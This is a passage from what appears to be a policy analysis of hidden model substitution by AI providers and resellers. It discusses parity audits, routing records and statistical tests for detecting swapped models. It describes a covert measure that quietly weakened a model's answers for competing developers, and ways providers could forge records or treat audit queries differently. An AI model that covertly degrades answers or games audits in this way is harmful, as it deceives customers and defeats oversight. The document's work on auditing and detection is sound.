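0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%,

compared with 90% for the provider's app. An auditor who sends enough test questions through both can detect this gap. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number needed in each group:

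n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.14) / (0.90 − 0.86)² ≈ 1,030.

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap, and 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. An auditor with access to both services could easily send 1,030 requests through each.

If the provider instead switches 20% of everyone's requests, its own app also scores 86%. The true gap is then zero, so this comparison cannot reveal the substitution, however many requests are sampled.

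Most real cases could fall somewhere in between. If the provider switches a share ε_R of its rivals' requests and a share ε_O of its own app's, the gap in accuracy is

(ε_R − ε_O) × 20 percentage points.

A provider that switches 20% of its rivals' requests and 15% of its own leaves a gap of one point. Detecting that gap takes about 18,000 requests per group, and the gap would still greatly understate how often rivals receive the wrong model.

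### Why measures of speed can reward substitution

Besanson and Celani's definition of discrimination covers access to particular models and versions, but none of their audit's three measures shows which model wrote an answer or whether the answer was right.

A smaller model often answers faster, so substitution could even improve the provider's score. Suppose 90% of requests from the provider's own app take 5 seconds and the longest 10% take 20. Equivalent requests from rivals go through a slower queue and take 6 and 24 seconds. The test flags the 20% difference at the 95th percentile, 24 seconds against 20.

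The provider could correct this by shortening the queue. It could also send the rivals' longest requests to a smaller model that takes half the time. The rivals' 95th-percentile response time would drop to 12 seconds, and they would appear in the audit to be getting much better service than the provider's own app. Long requests also tend to be difficult, so the smaller model would get the requests it was most likely to get wrong.

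The other measures have the same weakness. A provider that returns an error when a model is overloaded, as Anthropic does for its API customers, adds to its error rate. If it silently used a less busy model instead, it would record no error. A provider could likewise reduce rejections by using a cheaper model to answer customers who have reached their quota. A parity duty limited to these measures could therefore encourage the substitutions that customers most want to know about.

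### Adding answer quality or model identity

Measuring the quality of answers would reveal much of the selective substitution that speed tests miss. Besanson's April paper suggests running benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to check whether different classes of customers have access to models of different ability. The same method could test whether customers who order the same model get equally good answers.

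The auditor would still have to make the comparison fair. A provider's own app may add hidden instructions, search documents or use tools that are not available through the API, so its answers could be better even if both services used the same model. Besanson suggests matching the instructions and document searches in both tests, but still counting privileged access to tools as possible discrimination. Matching them requires the provider's cooperation, since an outsider usually cannot change the app's instructions.

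If the 15% tolerance is to apply to answers, the regulator also needs to specify whether it measures correct or wrong answers, because the same provider could pass on one measure and fail on the other. In the example with selective substitution, the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 86%, a relative drop of 4%. The provider could switch two thirds of its rivals' requests before that drop reached 15%. Wrong answers rise from 10% to 14%, a relative increase of 40%, and on that measure the provider exceeds the tolerance once it switches more than 7.5% of requests.

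A test of ability would also miss substitutes that are just as capable but have weaker safeguards. A parity test based on text quality would have rated Kadadekar's compressed Llama model above the original, even though the compressed model refused far fewer harmful requests. To detect the change, an auditor has to send harmful requests as well and compare the refusals.

Comparing model identity is more direct. If the auditor could reliably find out which model wrote each answer, a few requests would often be enough. If 20% of requests go to a substitute model, a random sample of 14 requests has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But the auditor could not rely on the model name given in the answer, and comparing identity alone would miss a change in classifiers or hidden instructions.

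A parity test cannot detect uniform substitution with either measure. If the provider sends 20% of all requests to the substitute, the named model answers 80% of requests in both groups, so the groups have matching identity and accuracy scores. To detect the substitution, the auditor needs a fixed standard, like the benchmarks that telecom regulators used when there was no retail service to compare. If the named model is known to score 90% on the test, about 480 requests are enough to detect a drop to 86% with the same error risks as before. A provider that failed this test would have broken a promise about what it delivers, even if it had treated all its customers equally.

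### The known substitutions under a parity test

Most of the substitutions that companies have acknowledged either affected all customers alike or treated them differently for a reason the proposals would probably accept. The table assumes that the auditor can measure answer quality, refusals and model identity as well as speed.

| Substitution | Relevant comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
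| Claude Fable 5's visible fallback | Customers who send the same flagged request | No gap if the classifiers treat them alike |
| Fable 5's hidden weakening, as first planned | Outside AI developers and Anthropic's own researchers | A gap in quality if Anthropic's researchers used the full model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 | Flagged users and verified users | A gap in identity, which OpenAI could probably justify |
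| DeepSeek's V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash | All customers who request V4 Pro | No gap |
| Gemini through Google and OpenRouter | Direct customers and gateway customers | A gap in refusals, with an uncertain cause |
| Unofficial resellers' substitute models | Customers of the same reseller | No gap if the reseller deceives everyone alike |

The hidden measure in Fable 5 comes closest to the conduct the duty is meant to prevent, because it would have weakened answers for developers who compete with Anthropic. But Anthropic could have described it as equal treatment, since the rule applied to a type of request and named no customers. To find discrimination, a regulator would have to look at who was affected and count Anthropic's own researchers as a comparable group. Ramzanali and Rajan say their principle covers a provider's own uses, but their draft statute refers to "customers", which might exclude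 an internal research team.

An ordinary audit would probably have missed the measure anyway, because Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 1,030 requests would have about a one-in-four chance of including an affected request. The auditor would have had to specifically test questions about training AI models.

This duty is hardest to apply to unofficial resellers. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft covers anyone who uses interstate communications to "offer a foundation model", which could include a small reseller. But a reseller that substitutes the same cheaper model for every customer does not discriminate between them. Its answers would look worse than those from the developer's API, but the duty does not require one company to match another's service.

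## What a routing-disclosure duty would put on record

If a record of what happened to each request named the model that answered, it could expose even a substitution that affects every customer alike, which a parity test misses. The main proposals of 2026 call for records or published policies, but none clearly requires a record of which model answered.

### Tools, prices and policies

Besanson and Celani propose a routing-transparency duty alongside two equal-treatment duties. A provider would have to keep records of which tools its system could have used for a task, which one it chose and, if the system ranks tools, how it ranked them. The records would also show whether a commercial relationship had limited the options or influenced the ranking. They would cover the outcome of the choice but not the model's reasoning.

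A tool here is a program or service that a model can call on, such as a flight search. Suppose a traveler asks a chatbot to book a flight. The record might show that three booking services were eligible, that the chatbot chose the one it had ranked second, and that the chatbot's provider owns a stake in that service. This would be very useful to an auditor looking for favoritism. But the record could be complete without showing whether a cheaper model had handled the whole conversation in place of the one the traveler selected.

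Besanson's April paper leaves the ranking out of the required entries, so an auditor would no longer see that the chatbot had passed over the top-ranked option. It also adds a ban on systematically sending users to the provider's own services when other companies' services are objectively better. Neither version includes the model that answered among the required entries.

A regulator could try to read "tool" broadly enough to include models. Routing a request to a model is much like a chatbot's choice of a booking service, and Besanson and Celani count access to particular models among the ways a provider can discriminate. Even then, the entry for commercial relationships would not cover the usual reasons for a switch. Anthropic owns both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so no outside relationship explains a fallback from one to the other. The same is true when a provider moves requests to its own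 smaller model to save money. The record would need an entry for the reason for each switch.

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute would instead require a provider to post its prices, its policies on denying service and its policies on quality of service in an "easily accessible and public location" on its website. The quality policies include any rules about who gets priority.

This clause might have improved the disclosure of Fable 5's hidden measure, since page 13 of a 319-page document is not easily accessible. Developers would have learned of the measure sooner, but they still would not have known which answers it had weakened. The draft's exception for protection against malicious activity also applies to the transparency clause, so a provider might cite that exception to keep a policy on safeguards off its website.

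### Disclosure of restricted models

Section 9.2 of Besanson's April paper adds a duty that concerns models directly. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.7 to all paying customers while giving a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about a dozen partners. Under the proposal, a regulated provider that reserves a more capable model for some customers would have to do three things:

- **Explain the restriction:** The provider publishes its reasons before it starts to enforce the restriction.
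- **Justify the choice of partners:** An audit checks that the partners include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and that the provider has not excluded competitors for commercial reasons.
- **Describe the path to release:** The provider publishes the technical conditions for wider access and reviews them periodically.

A restriction imposed for genuine safety reasons is presumptively acceptable if the provider meets all three requirements.

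Under this duty, customers would learn that a stronger model exists and why they cannot use it. OpenAI would have had to explain in advance why verified users kept GPT-5.3-Codex when others could lose it. But the duty concerns access to a model, so a programmer would not learn from it which model had written a particular piece of code.

The proposal can also miss restrictions that affect very few customers, because its measure shrinks with the share of customers affected. Besanson scores a restriction by the product τκ, where τ is the normalized gap in benchmark performance between the restricted model and the public one, and κ is the share of paying customers who lack access. A product above 0.2 counts toward regulation if the provider is also not transparent enough. For Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities, Besanson roughly judges τ to be between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ to be 0.95, so the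 product is between 0.24 and 0.38.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden measure to affect fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations count as a class of customers, κ is below 0.001. Even if the measure had made the model useless to them (τ = 1), τκ would have been less than a two-hundredth of the threshold. A measure aimed at a few competitors therefore has little effect on the formula's result, however badly it treats them.

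If Anthropic were already subject to the duty for other reasons, the three requirements would apply to a gap of any size. An auditor could then ask why the measure affected competing developers. But Anthropic would have met the first requirement by publishing its reasons in the system card, even though doing so did not identify which answers were weakened.

### What disclosure exposed in networks

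American regulators introduced a disclosure rule for internet providers after the cable company Comcast secretly disrupted BitTorrent in 2007. BitTorrent is a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Comcast's equipment sent both computers in a transfer a forged instruction to close the connection, which appeared to come from the other computer.

Robb Topolski, a Comcast customer with experience in testing network software, noticed that his uploads kept failing and investigated. The Associated Press and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then ran their own transfers and found the same interference. Recordings of the traffic at both ends were convincing evidence because they showed that each computer had received messages the other had never sent. Comcast had at first denied blocking any traffic.

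In 2008, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered Comcast to stop and to disclose how it managed its network. A federal appeals court overturned the order in 2010, holding that the FCC had not shown it had the authority to issue it. That December, the FCC adopted a general transparency rule that required broadband companies to publish accurate information about their traffic management, performance and commercial terms. The rule survived a 2014 decision that struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination adopted with it.

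Under this rule, Comcast would have had to publish its policy on BitTorrent. That would have spared Topolski much of his investigation, but a customer whose upload failed would still have needed a test to find out whether Comcast was responsible. From 2011, the FCC supplemented the companies' own statements about performance by publishing speed measurements from devices in volunteers' homes.

Telephone regulation came closer to a record of each request. In the early 2010s, many long-distance calls to rural areas failed. Local phone companies there charged high fees to complete a call, so long-distance companies handed calls to intermediaries that looked for the cheapest route, and these intermediaries often handed the calls to others. Some callers heard ringing when the phone at the other end wasn't ringing.

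In 2013, the FCC required the larger long-distance companies to log their attempted calls to rural areas. For each call, they had to record whether someone answered and which intermediary, if any, they handed the call to. They had to keep the data for six months and submit summaries every quarter. The FCC also prohibited false ringing.

These logs could show that one intermediary completed fewer calls than another. But a long-distance company usually knew only the first intermediary, and the call might fail two or three steps later. The companies also compiled their figures inconsistently, which made the figures less useful. In 2018, the FCC ended the quarterly reports and made the companies monitor their intermediaries instead. A law passed that year required the intermediaries to register with the FCC and meet quality standards.

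A record of AI routing would have the same two problems. If it ended at the reseller, it would not show what the reseller's supplier had done. If each company decided for itself what counted as a switch, nobody could compare their figures.

Article 6(8) of the EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring gatekeepers to give advertisers and publishers, on request and free of charge, the data they need to verify advertisements independently. This includes data that the gatekeeper has not aggregated. An advertiser that has paid for a million views can run its own software on the data and might find that automated programs accounted for many of those views. The article does not cover answers from AI models, but the same approach would give an app maker its individual routing records instead of a monthly average.

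### A record that identifies the served system

A useful record would begin with the model name the customer requested and the build that served the request, meaning the exact weights at a stated precision. A provider can identify a build without revealing its weights by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes.

The record also needs the versions of the hidden instructions and of safety layers such as classifiers and filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that only Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests, but a record of the weights alone would be identical for the two models.

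Version numbers matter because safety layers can change while the model's name stays the same, as Fable 5's did in July and August. The fallback model can change too. Anthropic now sends biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so two laboratories that both report "Fable 5 with fallback" may have used different pairs of models.

Another entry should cover changes made while the model is running, such as the steering vectors that Anthropic considered for Fable 5's hidden measure. A record that listed only the weights, instructions and classifiers could have looked normal. Researchers objected to the hidden measure partly because it could distort evaluations, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026). With this entry, a tester could have excluded the affected answers.

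Finally, the record should list the available options, the reason for any switch and the name of every intermediary. Anthropic publishes a sample API response in which Fable 5 declines a request and Opus 4.8 answers it. The table compares a completed record for that fallback with what the response contains.

| Entry | This fallback | In the API response? |
|---|---|---|
| Name requested | claude-fable-5 | Yes |
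| Options open | Opus 4.8, the only fallback the customer had named | No, but the customer's own request lists it |
| Build served | Opus 4.8, with a hash of the weights and the precision | Model name only |
| Changes while running | Any steering, added weights or edits to the prompt | No |
| Hidden instructions | Version used in each attempt, or "none" | No |
| Safety layers | Versions of the classifiers on both models | No |
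| Reason for the switch | Refusal by a classifier, category "cyber" | Yes |
| Intermediaries | None, if the customer called Anthropic directly | No |

The response contains a separate entry for each attempt. In the sample, Fable 5 processed 535 input tokens and generated no output, while Opus 4.8 processed 412 and generated 264. Anthropic uses these entries for billing, since it charges each attempt at the rates of the model that ran. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model and charged the full price would have no such reason to list that model.

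An accurate entry can still be misleading if an intermediary changes the request. Anthropic copies the requested model's name from the request it receives. If the laboratory app asks a reseller for Fable 5 and the reseller's software changes this to an older Claude model, Anthropic's response will correctly list the older model as the one requested. The reseller would have to add an entry with the name it received and the name it passed on. This should take little work, because relay software such as New API already stores both.

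### What services disclose now

In Anthropic's apps, the notice and label that accompany a fallback, including one from Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, give users the two facts they need most. Neither identifies the classifier version.

Developers can get more detail through the API by checking a marker in the response, which lists the model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the refusal. The category can be empty because some refusals do not fit a named one. Anthropic does not publish the default routes for each model, so a developer who requests the default fallback instead of naming a model can learn which model Anthropic chose only from the response.

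The marker also disappears after the first switch. For about an hour, Anthropic remembers which model took over a conversation and can send later messages straight to it. Fable 5 never receives those messages, so it doesn't decline them, and the responses contain no marker. If a conversation switches at the first message and continues for nine more, an app that displays a notice whenever it finds a marker could show one notice for ten answers from Opus. Reading the model name in every response would let the app label all ten correctly.

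If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through an answer and the developer is not streaming the text, Anthropic removes the unfinished part and has Opus start over. The list of attempts still shows how many tokens Fable 5 wrote, but the developer never sees the removed text.

Businesses can collect separate logs from Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, each refusal produces a log event that shows whether another model had already retried the request. If one had, the event omits the category of the refusal, so a company relying on these events could count its fallbacks but not see why they happened. The company could get the reason by storing the full API responses, but it would then also be storing the text of the answers.

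Anthropic can also withdraw a log. Claude Code used to send a "safety event" that recorded why its permission checks had refused an action, such as running a command. Version 2.1.312 removed the event, and no setting restores it. The event concerned permissions, not the choice of model, but it illustrates the risk of relying on voluntary records. A legal duty could require a provider to keep the same entries for years, so customers could compare them over time.

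OpenAI no longer switches models in some situations where it once did. If its API blocks a request over cybersecurity concerns, it returns an error with the code "cyber_policy" and no answer from another model. The error is inconvenient, but nobody can mistake it for the requested model's work. OpenAI also promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but this promise covers only the option to retry a request on a faster model, currently GPT-5.6 Luna.

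### Notices that never reach the user

A provider can report a model switch correctly without the user seeing the report. The Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes a Codex subscriber who noticed on February 12, 2026, that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the response from OpenAI's server included the name of a GPT-5.2 version, which the app had not displayed.

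Four days later, *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026) changed the Codex code to compare the two names. The program would show one warning per turn if the server reported a different model from the one requested, even if the change came partway through an answer. A further change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, added a general message that other apps built on Codex could display in their own way. Its description mentions capacity planning as a possible future use, so the same message could later be used to report a switch made because a model was overloaded.

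Apps from other companies add another step at which a notice can get lost. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among several developers' models. When Anthropic's safeguards moved a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, Cursor still labeled the request Fable 5 and displayed no notice. A user who suspected a switch had to check the usage or billing breakdown, where Opus 4.8 appeared next to Fable 5. Cursor's staff confirmed this when a user asked, and logged a request for a visible indicator.

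Anthropic had not hidden anything from Cursor, since an API response includes the name of the model that answered. But the programmer was Cursor's customer, not Anthropic's direct customer, so Anthropic would have satisfied a disclosure duty that applied only to it while the programmer remained uninformed. To reach the programmer, the duty would also have to require apps to pass the notice on.

Software can record which model produced each answer. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does this, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. In June 2026, Inspect's fallback option worked only with Anthropic's own API. If a tester used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Inspect ignored the option and displayed a warning.

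Gateways may add very little information to a response. Cloudflare resells access to models, and in its sample response for Fable 5, the only gateway entry concerns the source of the access key. The response includes the model's name but not the steps between Cloudflare and Anthropic.

### Users, business customers and auditors

The full record would be of little use to the technician who asks about a toxin sample. Most people can't interpret a hash of the weights, and a page of version numbers could distract them from the fact that another model answered. A short notice of that fact, with the reason, is enough. Such notices are easy to display, but people may stop reading them if they appear too often. They can also help an attacker work out what triggers a classifier, which was Anthropic's original reason for hiding one of its safeguards.

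The company that makes the technician's app could use much more of the record. It could check whether complaints began on the day a classifier changed, or rerun its safety tests after learning that Opus 5 was answering a third of its toxin questions. To do this, it needs a record with a stable format and a separate entry for each request.

Storing the records would be a small burden. If a provider answered a billion requests a day and each record took up one kilobyte, six months of records would come to about 180 terabytes, which is little for a company that runs large data centers. Engineering would be a greater burden, because the provider would have to track every version of every component and its customers would have to write software to read the results.

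A routing record also raises privacy concerns if it includes the conversation. Claude Code's logs omit the text of prompts and answers by default. A routing record could do the same, since the name and version of a model reveal nothing about the question. The reason for a switch is more sensitive. An employee might not want an employer to see that a classifier had flagged a message as a biological risk, particularly if it was a false alarm.

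The information a customer can get today depends partly on what they pay. Anthropic offers log export for Cowork, its product for office tasks, only on Team and Enterprise plans, and transcripts only on Enterprise. A freelancer who does the same work on an individual plan gets neither. A legal duty could make the basic record available to everyone and still let providers charge for tools to analyze it.

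Auditors need access to material that providers have good reasons not to publish. They might have to read the hidden instructions themselves, see how sensitive each classifier is and examine contracts with favored partners. They can also compare rerouting rates across customers. If 3% of an app maker's requests go to another model, an auditor with records for both apps can check whether the provider's competing app has the same rate, which the app maker cannot tell from its own records.

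This access is expensive because the auditor has to understand the provider's systems and keep its secrets. A leak could reveal how to get around the provider's safeguards. Besanson lists monitoring costs as the main drawback of the proposal. Besanson and Celani favor periodic audits with standard tests, temporary measures when an audit finds discrimination, and penalties based on the provider's revenue from running models. An annual audit would suit a stable service, but Fable 5's safeguards changed several times in its first three months. The auditor would need records from the whole period, because a test on the day of the visit would cover only the latest version.

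### The provider writes the record

Users, businesses and auditors would depend on a record written by the company whose conduct it describes. The Codex subscriber could identify GPT-5.2 only because OpenAI's server reported its name truthfully. A reseller that changes the model name could also fill in the rest of the record to match, including the hash of the named model's weights if the developer has published it. The extra detail would make the forged record look more convincing than a bare model name.

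A legal duty would still make deception riskier. A provider that now hides a switch by not mentioning it would have to make a false entry, which an employee might report or an auditor might find inconsistent with the company's computing bills. These risks are real for a large developer with many employees but much smaller for an unofficial reseller run by two people, who may keep no other logs and never face an audit.

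Adding entries to the record cannot solve this problem, because the same company would write them. Topolski could challenge Comcast because he had captured the traffic on his own computer. An API customer can capture the answer and the accompanying record, but not the computation that produced them, because it ran on someone else's machine.

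## How to check that the disclosed model is the one that ran

A customer who doubts a routing record can send test questions and compare the answers with those from a genuine copy of the disclosed model. This costs little, needs no permission and works well against a reseller that swaps the model on every request. It works much less well when a provider swaps the model on only a few requests, or when nobody outside the company has a genuine copy. Evidence from the machines that ran the model can help in some of these cases, but only if the provider cooperates.

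### Comparing two sets of answers

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model often answers the same question differently. Turning off the randomness does not make exact comparison reliable. Cai and colleagues turned it off and put 100 questions to two open models. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. An auditor therefore has to compare patterns across many answers.

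Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the method that most later work starts from. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the genuine model and several from the suspect service, then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

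Here y and y′ are answers from the genuine model, z and z′ are answers from the suspect service, k is a score for how similar two answers are, and E is an average. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a score that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

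Suppose the prompt asks for a coin toss. The genuine model answers "heads" 80% of the time and the suspect service does so 50% of the time, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two genuine answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two suspect answers match with probability 0.5, and a genuine answer matches a suspect one with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

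The MMD would rarely be exactly zero in a small sample, even for an honest service. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers to each prompt into two random piles and recalculates it, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the two models differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Power is the probability that the test flags a service that has changed the model, here by compressing it or adding a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and flagged 11. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's published weights than a different model's answers would have.

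The method weakens quickly when a provider switches only some requests. If it switches a share ε of them, the MMD falls to ε² times its value for a complete switch. In the coin example, switching 20% of requests leaves an MMD of 0.0072, one twenty-fifth of the original. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large Llama model's answers with answers from an 8-bit version, the test did no better than chance. They also trained text classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, and these were right about half the time.

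### Ranking answers with the genuine weights

An auditor who has the model's weights can get more information out of each answer. Zhu and colleagues designed a rank-based uniformity test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service:

1. The auditor sends the service a prompt, then generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a genuine copy of the model.
2. The genuine copy scores all 101 answers. At each position it ranks every possible next token from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
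3. The auditor works out where the service's answer falls among the 100 genuine ones.
4. The auditor repeats this for many prompts and checks whether the positions are spread evenly.

The position for each prompt is a number between 0 and 1:

r = (L + U × T) / 100,

where L is the number of genuine answers with a lower score, T the number with the same score, and U a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the genuine model, every position is equally likely. If it runs a substitute that often picks words the genuine model considers unlikely, the positions cluster near 1. The test measures unevenness with

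ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest position, and the sum runs over all n prompts. A large ω² counts against the service.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of switched requests from 0 to 100%. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, but at most 0.13 for 8-bit versions. It was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the service had added hidden instructions meant to bypass the model's refusals. The test can therefore detect a change that weakens safeguards without changing the weights, even though its prompts come from ordinary conversations.

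### Honest differences that look like substitution

A test this sensitive can also flag an honest provider. When Zhu and colleagues applied the MMD test to Mistral 7B as served by Hugging Face, it flagged the service in every trial. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

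Hidden instructions cause the same problem more often. *AgentProv* tested five open models with three system messages, ranging from a single space to a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights never changed, yet the MMD test flagged 10 of the 15 model-message combinations and the rank test flagged 8. Such differences are common, since 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints in the same study deviated from the model's official template.

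*AgentProv* avoids most of these false alarms by testing which tools a model picks instead of how it words its answers. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services, and records how often the model picks each one. These frequencies differ between models from different developers, and a change in instructions rarely alters them. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and wrongly flagged 1 of the 15 combinations with added instructions.

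*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a service with facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models get common facts right, and a model's guesses about very obscure ones are inconsistent. Between these extremes, some questions consistently get a particular answer from one model, sometimes a wrong one, that other models don't give. The auditor has the genuine model propose such questions, keeps those it answers consistently under different settings, and measures how often its answers still change. The suspect service fails if its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often than that.

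For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of 224 questions. Allowing for sampling error, Fang and colleagues' method puts the true rate at no more than 4% to 5%. One reseller's "Claude Sonnet 4.6" failed the check because its answers differed from the genuine model's on 43.8% of the questions. Another reseller's version differed on 2.2% and passed.

In tests on 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was cheaper or in the same price range. It rejected none of the 16 genuine controls in those tests and none of the 28 in a new round in September 2026. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding the one-time cost of preparing the questions.

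*API-TAIL* takes honest variation into account when it sets its threshold. Using the genuine weights, the auditor calculates how surprising each answer is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

For each token, s is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the expected surprisal, and σ² is the variance. The sums run over the whole answer. An unusual temperature or a default instruction tends to shift z for all answers together, so the auditor first picks the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall. Answers from a substitute model tend to stand out even after this correction. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

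This produced false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits at each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. Without the configurations that discourage repetition, the test would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits of short answers.

The random-number test by Zhang and colleagues, which identifies models by biases in the "random" numbers and strings they produce, shows how much false alarms depend on the set-up. Its designers measured a false-positive rate of 1.7%, but when Fang and colleagues adapted the test for their own comparison, it rejected 4 of 16 genuine models.

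| Test | What the auditor needs | Answers per audit | Result when only some requests are switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gao and colleagues | Answers from the genuine model | 250 | No better than chance at 20% |
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 100 | Depends heavily on the substitute |
| Random numbers, Zhang and colleagues | A trusted endpoint | Set by a pilot study | Caught 30% switching in 85% of audits, on average |
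| Edge of knowledge, Fang and colleagues | The official API | 105 to 681, doubled for partial switching | 95% power once 15% to 55% are switched |
| Tool choice, *AgentProv* | Weights or the official API | 1,000 | Caught 70% switching, missed 50% |
| *API-TAIL* | Weights | 200 | Power of at least 69% at 10% switching in 13 of 16 settings |

A test that disregards hidden instructions may pass a service whose instructions weaken the model's refusals. But a test that is sensitive to instructions may flag a service that is open about them. *API-TAIL* flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the endpoint openly documents its system prompt. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences count.

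### How many queries an auditor needs

If a provider switches a random share ε of requests, the chance that n test queries include at least one switched answer is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. To make that chance 95%, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε).

This comes to 59 queries if the provider switches 5% of requests, and 9,985 if it switches 0.03%, the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden measure in Fable 5 to affect.

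Even 9,985 queries are enough only if the test questions resemble the provider's real traffic. An auditor who asked about AI development, the measure's target, a tenth as often as customers do would need about 100,000 queries, and one who never asked about it would find nothing. An auditor who already suspected that subject would need far fewer. If the measure had affected half of all questions about training infrastructure, five such questions would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one affected answer.

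Receiving a switched answer is not the same as recognizing it. Zhang and colleagues treat each answer as either typical of the genuine model or suspicious. If genuine answers look suspicious with probability α and substituted ones with probability q, the share of suspicious answers is

(1 − ε)α + εq.

Suppose a test flags 1% of genuine answers (α) and 50% of switched answers (q) as suspicious. Switching 5% of requests to another model raises the share of suspicious answers from 1% to 3.45%, and an auditor needs about 200 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Switching 0.03% raises the share only to 1.015%, and the auditor then needs about 2.8 million answers, because genuine answers flagged by mistake far outnumber the switched answers the test catches.

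Better tests can reduce α, but q is also low when the substitute is very similar to the disclosed model. *API-TAIL* almost always failed to detect the previous release of Qwen's 27-billion-weight model, as served on the developer's own platform, when answers were long. Even with 400 requests, a quarter of them switched, the test's power was only 7%. These calculations also assume that the provider handles test queries like any others. Because it may not, a clean result is weaker evidence about ordinary requests than the calculations imply.

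### The missing reference for closed models

Every outside test needs a reference to compare against, and for a closed model the only one is usually the developer's API. That is enough to check resellers. *AgentProv* compared nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter with OpenAI's own endpoints and found no significant differences. Fang and colleagues tested six smaller platforms and found more problems: 7 of 28 endpoints failed, and six of those seven sold Claude models. On seven platforms that offered Claude Opus 4.6 in a cheaper and a more expensive tier, the cheaper tier failed on five platforms and the more expensive tier failed on one. The pattern is consistent with cost-cutting, but a failed test cannot show why the answers differ.

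The official API is of little use as a reference for detecting substitutions by the developer itself. If the developer switches models for everyone, the reference changes along with the service, and the comparison shows no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API with its own earlier answers. This can reveal an unannounced change, but it cannot show whether the earlier version was the advertised one, because a substitution that began on launch day would be part of the baseline.

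An access duty could require developers to offer a reference endpoint that serves a fixed build with published settings for as long as anyone sells the model under that name. Customers of resellers could use it to check what they had bought, even if they could not normally buy from the developer. The endpoint would have to run the complete served system, including the classifiers. Without them, customers could not use the endpoint to check safeguards, and opening it to the public could be dangerous.

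The developer would also run the reference endpoint. Even with a duty to provide it, the developer could run the genuine model there and a cheaper one elsewhere. A comparison could expose that difference, but a developer that weakened the model in both places would pass. An independent laboratory could run the reference itself from a copy of the weights, but developers guard their weights closely, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Running the reference endpoint on hardware that can prove which software it loaded might be more practical. The extra cost would be small because the endpoint would handle little traffic.

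### Hardware attestation

Attestation uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. When the environment starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with one the provider has published. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the graphics processor (GPU) adds a report confirming that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip running in confidential mode.

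Confidential computing now slows well-configured systems only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without this protection on one computer with eight GPUs. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Standard software with poor settings lost 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but other measurements are similar. Cai and colleagues found a loss of 2.9% on an older GPU handling 64 requests at once, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a loss of less than 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a large one.

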